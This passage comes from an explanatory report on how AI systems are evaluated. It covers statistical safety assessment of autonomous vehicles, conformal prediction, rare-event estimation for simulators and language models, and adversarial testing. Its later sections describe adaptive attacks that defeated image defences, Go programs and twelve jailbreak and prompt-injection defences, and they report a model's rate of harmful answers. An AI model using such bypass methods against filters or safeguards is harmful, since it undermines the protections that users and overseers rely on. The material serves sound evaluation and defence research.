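The argument now depends on the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n previous uses. If we start with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier cars developed this way, all known to be 100 times safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, showing that for even one car would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

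Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source is a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional means. But a proof about the braking monitor's code does not cover the sensors, so 90% for the whole car still looks hard to defend.

The method can also be too optimistic because it uses one failure rate for all roads and weather, as Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) gives an invented example with five kinds of driving conditions, each with its own accident rate. The cars drive 500 miles without an accident, but they meet the most dangerous conditions much more often than expected. With Popov's starting figures, the expected number of accidents per 1,000 miles rises from 2.29 to 2.45. The estimated accident rate falls for every condition, but the greater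 share of dangerous conditions outweighs this, which an analysis with a single rate would miss.

In the same example, Popov found conservative Bayesian inference only slightly too optimistic when there were no accidents. After two accidents it was so pessimistic that he considered it practically useless.

Missing detail in the records causes a related problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the records would distinguish the two. But if it makes one error after 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who doesn't know the type of error would ask for roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore the lost confidence. An assessor who knows the type would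 ask for about 10 trillion, or might never regain confidence, depending on the prior. This is because a good monitor might practically never make that type of error, so seeing one is evidence that this monitor is not good.

Salako and Muhammad also examined the case where an assessor doubts that the tests are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look more like the result of a long stretch of easy conditions than of a reliable system.

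### Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

A failure rate does not help a user decide which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. The set contains the correct answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, for any model, however badly it performs.

Take the post office's digit reader and an error rate of 1%:

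1. The engineers collect 999 images that the network has not trained on, together with the correct digits. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each image, they calculate a score for the correct digit, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives it. A high score means that the truth surprised the network.
3. They sort the 999 scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. The general rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by the desired success rate, here 1,000 × 0.99, and round up.
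4. For a new image, they score all ten digits and keep every digit whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.97, the set contains every digit that the network gives a probability of at least 3%. A clear 7 might produce the set {7}, and a smudged 7 might produce {1, 7}, in which case the office could send the smudged digit to a human reader.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 999 old cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. If no scores are tied, the new image's true score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the truth only if that rank is 991 or higher, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but its sets may be too large to be useful.

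The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. With 999 calibration cases, the true error rate of any one system will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Engineers who want at least 95% confidence that their system errs less than 1% of the time can use the 995th smallest score instead, which makes the prediction sets larger.

The guarantee is also an average over all the mail. Suppose 0.5% of the images contain an unusual style of handwriting, and the sets for those images never include the correct answer. If the sets for the other images miss it about 0.5% of the time, the total error rate is about 1% and the guarantee holds, but it doesn't benefit the people who write that way.

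The engineers can calibrate separately for a group they know about, but an error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases from that group. If the group makes up 0.5% of the mail, finding that many would take about 20,000 images. The engineers cannot calibrate separately for a group that nobody has identified. The guarantee also does not protect against an attacker, because the attacker's images are not exchangeable with ordinary mail.

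### When new cases differ from old ones

Exchangeability fails when the mail changes. If 5% of the images come from a new scanner and the rest are as before, the prediction sets might miss the true label on all those from the new scanner, so the error rate could rise to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. This limit is useful only to someone who knows how much of the mail has changed.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that adjusts itself as cases arrive. After each image, the system learns the correct digit and changes the error rate α that it uses to set the threshold:

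new α = old α + γ × (0.01 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the correct digit and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly α adjusts. With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α by 0.00495 and each success raises it by 0.00005, so 99 successes cancel one miss. If α starts at 0.01, two misses in quick succession reduce it to about 0.0001. That is stricter than 999 calibration cases can support, so the sets contain all ten digits for about the next 18 images, until α recovers enough.

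Over T images, the share of misses differs from 1% by at most 199/T for this choice of γ. After 19,900 images the share is at most 2%, even if an attacker picked every image. But this guarantee covers only the long-run average. The misses could all fall in the week after a new scanner arrives, and the system could offset them later with sets that contain every digit. The guarantee also requires the correct answer after every case, which a hospital may not have for months.

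Another approach is to test whether exchangeability still holds and raise an alarm if it doesn't. Vovk and colleagues designed such tests as a betting game. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on where each new score will rank among all the scores so far. Suppose it always bets on the highest tenth. Its money is multiplied by 2.8 if the score lands there and by 0.8 otherwise. Under exchangeability the game is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. In a fair game, the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, so an alarm set at that level has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs.

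If a change puts 30% of new scores in the range that used to hold the highest tenth, the money grows by about 16% per case at first and can reach 100 units after roughly 30 cases. If the change puts only 15% there, the money typically shrinks by about 3% per case over a long run, and the alarm will probably never sound. Other bets can detect smaller changes, though more slowly, but the absence of an alarm never proves that nothing has changed. A test can also use the images alone, without the correct digits, but it then misses changes in the correct answer for the same input, such as when a drug starts to fail against a resistant infection that looks the same as before.

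An alarm doesn't repair the guarantee. The engineers have to collect new calibration cases, and until then the system needs a fallback.

### How much evidence survives an update

So far only the model's inputs have changed, but an update changes the model itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Koopman similarly warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that each update could invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. Under the strict rule, a company that updates weekly would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night to complete 275 million miles on each version.

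Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when an update changes little. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 analysis allows part of it to count. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim in their earlier example. The number of new miles depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without a death |
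|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Only miles driven after the update can reduce the doubt about whether it made the car worse. At 99% confidence that it did not, a longer record for the old version, about 93 million miles by the same formula, would remove the need for new driving. At 80% confidence, new driving would be needed however long the old record was.

The last row's 170 million miles is also more than the 69 million that starting again would take. The comparison is slightly unfair, because starting again assumes 90% confidence that the new version is 100 times safer than human drivers, while the 170 million figure assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

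The same question arises when only a system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter evidence adds very little. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

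It is hard to justify 99% confidence that an update to a learned system did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that even in conventional software, a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and that some large systems reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Programmers can often limit a fix in conventional code to one module, but retraining can change every parameter, so a network may improve on average and still get worse at recognising cyclists at dusk. A change control plan avoids relying on this confidence by requiring new tests for each version, but this is practical only for error rates that a modest test can measure.

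Engineers can replace some of the guesswork by running both versions on 3,000 randomly chosen recorded inputs that neither version trained on. If the new version never fails where the old one succeeded, the rule of three bounds the rate of such new failures at 0.1% of inputs. That bound may be tight enough for a digit reader, but it is about 100,000 times too weak for road deaths if each input stands for a mile of driving. Recordings also stop being realistic once the new version steers differently from the old one, because the other drivers in the recording cannot react. Engineers then need a simulator to calculate what would have happened next.

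## Simulation and targeted search for rare failures

A simulator can run thousands of drives at once, but waiting for rare failures is still slow. Suppose a simulated car crashes in one run in a million. The relative error of the measured crash rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so a 10% error takes 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs. Engineers can need far fewer runs if they make crashes more common in the simulation and then correct the estimated rate for that change.

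### Making failures common

This method is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Each crash gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose the car crashes in 10% of the altered runs and every crash has the same weight. That weight must be 0.000001/0.1, or one in 100,000. In 900 runs there will be about 90 crashes, which give an estimate of 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 900)) = 10%, so 900 altered runs are as precise as 100 million ordinary ones.

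A drive consists of many steps, and its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If a nearby car normally cuts in with probability 0.001 and the simulator raises this to 0.1, each cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001/0.1, or 0.01. Each time the car stays in its lane, the weight is multiplied by 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. The weights therefore vary between drives, and a few crashes with large weights can dominate the estimate, in which case an accurate estimate takes more runs.

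### Failures that the altered traffic misses

Suppose the car also hits pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, in three of every million ordinary runs. The true crash rate is then four in a million. If the altered traffic contains many cut-ins but no hidden pedestrians, the 900 runs will still give an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, and nothing in the results will show that three quarters of the crashes are missing.

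Q(x) must be above zero for every run that could end in a crash, but this is not enough to make the estimate reliable. If the altered traffic makes the pedestrian crashes ten times rarer instead of impossible, each one has a weight of 10. There is only a 0.03% chance of seeing one in 900 runs, and if it happens, the estimate jumps to more than one in 100. The average over a huge number of experiments would be correct, but almost every experiment would give a quarter of the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for models that generate text, where neglected kinds of failure end up with extremely large weights.

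A common precaution is to draw some runs from ordinary traffic. If 10% of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, however badly the engineers chose the altered traffic. But 90 ordinary runs will almost never include a three-in-a-million crash, so the engineers still have to think of hidden pedestrians or find them by searching.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting needs only a score for how close each run came to failure. For a car, the score could be the smallest gap to any other road user:

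1. Run 1,000 ordinary simulations and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these becomes the first threshold.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again.
3. Change each copy at random, for instance by altering what another driver does, and reject any change that takes the gap back above the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps likely runs more common than unlikely ones.
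4. Repeat with smaller and smaller gaps until a tenth of the runs end in a crash.

Each round keeps a tenth of the runs, so if the sixth threshold is a crash, the estimated rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, a 10% error takes 5,400 runs per round, or 32,400 in total. Well-chosen importance sampling needs only 900 runs, but someone has to design the altered traffic.

Splitting works poorly if the score gives no warning of the failure. A drive with a hidden pedestrian looks safe until the pedestrian appears, so the early rounds may discard it and keep close cut-ins instead. The method is even less likely to find a backdoor that responds to one exact pattern, because the system behaves normally on inputs close to that pattern.

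### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Mark Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors and the pedestrians' movements. The program receives a large penalty if the run ends without a collision, and a smaller penalty for each unlikely disturbance, equal to the negative logarithm of that disturbance's probability.

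For example, suppose sensor errors follow a bell curve. A single error of 4 standard deviations is e⁻⁸ times as likely as no error, while three errors of 2 standard deviations in a row are e⁻⁶ times as likely. If both sequences would cause a crash, the search should return the three moderate errors, which are 7.4 times as likely. Without the penalty for unlikely disturbances, it might return a scenario in which a pedestrian runs at the car impossibly fast.

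The search returns a specific crash that engineers can study, along with its likelihood. That likelihood is not the overall crash rate, which covers all the ways to crash, including those the search did not find.

### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to choose the altered traffic for importance sampling. The other vehicles in their simulation mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. The network is trained to reduce the error of the estimated crash rate, not to cause as many crashes as possible.

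Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of finding ways to make the car crash, because almost all of the training data was uneventful. Feng and colleagues discarded every time step at which a crash was not a realistic possibility in the next second or so. This removed 99.3% of the time steps and let the network learn.

The table shows how many tests each approach needs for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimated crash rate.

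| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the altered traffic as in ordinary traffic. The speed-up was smaller because the crashes had unequal weights. For the last two rows, a real car drove on a physical track while a simulator fed it virtual traffic. The ordinary-traffic figures in those rows must be calculations, because driving 25 million laps for comparison would be impossible.

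In the two-lane setting, Feng and colleagues checked their result against 234 million simulated runs in ordinary traffic and found that one variant of their training method underestimated the crash rate. Such a check becomes impractical when failures are much rarer or each run takes a lot of computation, which is when engineers most need importance sampling.

### Rare answers from language models

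A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that looks safe in one test may occasionally produce a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

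Angell and colleagues measured these rates with fewer answers by sampling from an altered version of the model that is more likely to comply. They weighted each answer by the probability the original model gives it, divided by the probability the altered model gives it. Because language models calculate these probabilities themselves, the weights don't depend on a simulator of the outside world. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, plain sampling would find no harmful answer in 500 tries about 95% of the time.

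The reference rates came from 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. Each estimate also covers only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A developer may test a thousand prompts before a release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The researchers measure this probability for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest.

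The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

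Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least one in a million and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the factor for each tenfold increase in prompts is two thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a logarithm of −6.1, or a p of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 should have a logarithm of −4.1, or a p of about 1.7%.

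Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, extrapolating by a factor of up to 1,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests on the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

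A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a model needs more work before release, but it would be weak support for a claim about the precise rate. Ten prompts determine the line, so a different test set can move it considerably. The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that source or attackers who adapt to the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures* adds that the pattern may come mainly from differences between prompts in the data set, which would make it weaker evidence of how a model's answers vary in one situation.

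A harmful answer can be likely across many prompts even when it is very unlikely for each one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### Estimating without samples

Sampling methods need to find some failures to estimate how likely failure is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers a network that fails only when a hash, a scrambled code computed from its input, has one particular value. No practical search can find such an input, but someone who understood the network could calculate the probability of failure, because each value of the hash is about equally likely.

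Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic and then train the model to reduce that estimate. They used small transformers to test methods for estimating the probability that random text from a given source makes a particular token the model's top choice. They ran about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did better overall than extrapolation from the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on.

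In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. They instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations, which change smoothly, unlike text. This avoided most of the zero estimates and had less bias than the earlier extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate. However, it samples from a simplified distribution fitted to the activations, and some of its large underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails.

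ARC's latest results come from a method that never runs the network on an input. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends such calculations through a whole network. At each layer, the method tracks the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and further corrections, called cumulants, for departures from a bell curve.

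The rare-event test used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million, 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, with a relative error below 30%. For events this rare, plain sampling with the same computation is less accurate than always guessing zero, because it usually finds no events and greatly overestimates the probability when it does find one.

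These networks were untrained, with random parameters and bell-curve inputs. Training creates structure that the present method doesn't track, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. The method also got worse with depth, and it did worse than sampling in some settings with eight hidden layers. In *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post, the centre's returning executive director gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

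### The simulator's own error

All the driving methods estimate the crash rate in the simulator. More runs bring the estimate closer to that rate, which may differ from the rate on real roads. Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, meaning that the altered traffic gives the same answer on average as their own simulation of ordinary traffic. They built that simulation from recorded driving, but it covers only road layouts and moving vehicles, and leaves out factors such as weather, roadworks and poor phone connections. A simulation of one automated car also could not have produced Waymo's backlog in San Francisco.

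A study of landslides shows how large this error can be. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a slope collapses, under two physical models of the same slope. The estimate was 9.1 in 10,000 (interval 6.5 to 12.0) under one model and 1.1 in 10,000 (interval 0.73 to 1.5) under the other. The intervals don't come close to overlapping because they include only sampling error.

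Estimates of rare-event probabilities are especially sensitive to small modelling errors. Suppose a car crashes only if the vehicle ahead brakes unusually hard, and the simulator draws braking strength from a normal distribution. If braking that hard has a one-in-a-million chance in the simulator, it lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the simulated one, the same braking is only 4.32 standard deviations above the mean and happens almost eight times as often. An engineer might not notice a 10% difference in ordinary driving data, which contain almost no examples of such hard braking.

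Engineers measure the gap between simulation and reality by comparing simulated and real events that are common enough to record. They can replay a recorded drive in the simulator and check whether the car makes the same decisions, or repeat a track test there. They can also compare simulated and real traffic by their distributions of speeds, distances between vehicles and near misses. In Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, entrants generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene and are scored on how well the versions match what really happened. A good score is evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic, but little evidence that it reproduces one-in-a-million behaviour. Checking that directly would take the millions of real drives that the simulation was meant to replace.

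Generative models let driving simulators show a much wider range of scenes. Older simulators use three-dimensional models that people built by hand. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data, even for events Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. This helps with the hidden-pedestrian problem because engineers can now test an unusual scene by describing it.

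A convincing picture of a tornado may still be wrong about how debris moves or how lidar reflects from it, and there may be no recording to compare it with. A scene generated from an engineer's typed description also has no natural probability P(x), so importance sampling cannot turn the resulting crashes into a rate unless someone separately estimates how often such scenes occur. The crashes are useful even without a rate, because engineers can recreate many of them on a test track with a real car and dummy obstacles. If the car also crashes there, the finding no longer depends on the simulator's accuracy.

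## Experiments in which attackers test the defences

Stress tests in a simulator look for the most likely failure, but an attacker can use any failure, however unlikely. Researchers therefore test defences by attacking them. The result depends heavily on how hard they try and whether they tailor the attack to the defence.

### Defences that stopped only the standard attack

Suppose a developer protects an image classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Projected gradient descent, the usual attack, starts by calculating how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's error. Moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.431 doesn't change what the network receives, so the calculation gives zero for almost every pixel and the attack has no direction to follow. The developer then measures almost perfect robustness, but small changes can still fool the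 network, because moving the same pixel to 0.46 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction, then apply the resulting change to the real system.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported breaking 13 more defences, even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A developer who wants a defence to work has little reason to keep attacking it after the first few attempts fail.

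Adaptive attacks also take a lot of expert time, and two experts may get different results. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard minimum test. It runs four attacks (listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Two are versions of projected gradient descent, and a third searches for the nearest misclassified image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so rounding does not disable it. The settings are fixed, so a developer cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

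The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to test defences. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack gave lower robustness estimates than the original publications in almost every case. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, partly because developers might otherwise design defences that withstand only AutoAttack.

AI may make adaptive attacks easier. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 87% of image defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. The models tested included Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, so current agents can probably break more.

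### The best image classifiers under attack

Adversarial training has held up best. Each training step attacks the training images, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading RobustBench network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best networks trained without regard to attacks reach 99.5% on unaltered images. The 98 ranked networks average 53.4% under attack and 87.5% on unaltered images.

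A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, which is only an upper limit because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Among the 2026 verification competition's set of trained classifiers, the highest certified accuracy at the same radius was about 35%, and the network that achieved it classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly. A developer who requires proof therefore gives up far more accuracy on unaltered images than one who relies on attack tests.

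The leading network uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which replaces values inside a trained network with their average when they are close to it. Like rounding, this removes the effect of small changes within that range, so adaptive attacks are a particularly useful check on this result.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how far more computing power could raise accuracy under attack. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

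In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. The errors are therefore partly due to the specification, which requires the original label for every image within the radius. This is consistent with the earlier finding that differently labelled images in the collection lie far apart, because that finding concerned real photographs, whereas an attack can construct an ambiguous image.

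### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could put any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

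When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first adversary won by getting it to end the game too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary was trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

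The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Human experts have also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs.

KataGo was vulnerable despite its high average skill because it learned by playing against itself. Suppose a dangerous ring appeared in one of every million training games. Losing all those games would reduce KataGo's overall win rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, so training would do little to correct the mistake. An opponent who knows about the mistake can produce a ring in every game. An idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training stops well short of that.

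### Three defences for Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, starting some training games from hand-made positions containing rings of stones. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, because the developer suspected that KataGo's convolutional network judged groups of stones by looking at small areas of the board.

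New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Highest reported win rate for a new attack | Attacker's share of the defender's training computation | Win rate when the defender examines 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | 92% | 8% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | Not given | 78% |

The original adversary never beat the program trained on hand-made positions, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs did not generalise from one to another. One adversary also found an unrelated strategy, in which it got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing, which let the adversary revive a group of its own stones that had been effectively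 lost.

The defences did make attacking harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program trained over nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one fixed attack took little computation, so training against enough different attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

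Go should be one of the easier domains in which to achieve robustness, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the programs play much better than people. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, and there is no final score to determine whether an answer was harmful.

### How much a failed attack proves

One successful attack refutes a robustness claim, but a failed attack shows only that a particular attacker did not succeed with a given budget. Repeating the same attack does not show whether a different one would succeed. Suppose the version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions had played a million games against the original adversary without losing. By the rule of three, its loss rate against that adversary would be below 0.0003% with 95% confidence. That bound would be correct, but a retrained adversary could still win 92% of games.

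A failed attack is more informative if the testers report their expertise, knowledge of the system, access and time. For example, readers can compare "five experts who knew the design and could make unlimited queries failed after 200 hours" with the attackers they expect. The same experts might still have succeeded with more time, and a more imaginative team might have succeeded sooner.

### Twelve language-model defences

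Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead used automated attacks that adjusted to each target's responses. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

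The table covers the eight defences tested on AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks used earlier for CaMeL. The automated attack could make up to 800 queries per case. The model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, because MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
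|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Separate filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
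| MetaSecAlign | Extra training | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The other four defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective instructions to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on extra training. Data Sentinel checks for injected instructions by testing whether a model can still repeat a secret. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack always got past it and made the model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

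When GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, had no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against it, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly on the fixed test with this model.

In the tests of filters, the automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real service would probably hide, so the filters may look weaker than they would be in practice. But the competition's participants defeated every defence they were given without knowing which ones they faced. On the 29 cases that both the participants and the automated attack attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%.

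Most individual attempts failed, however. In one case, MELON reduced the participants' success rate from 11.1% to 0.4% of attempts. At that lower rate, an attacker still has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 173 independent attempts. The success rate per attempt therefore matters most where each attempt takes substantial resources or risks detection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that a much larger exercise with the company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents.

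Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against such designs.

### Hours of expert work

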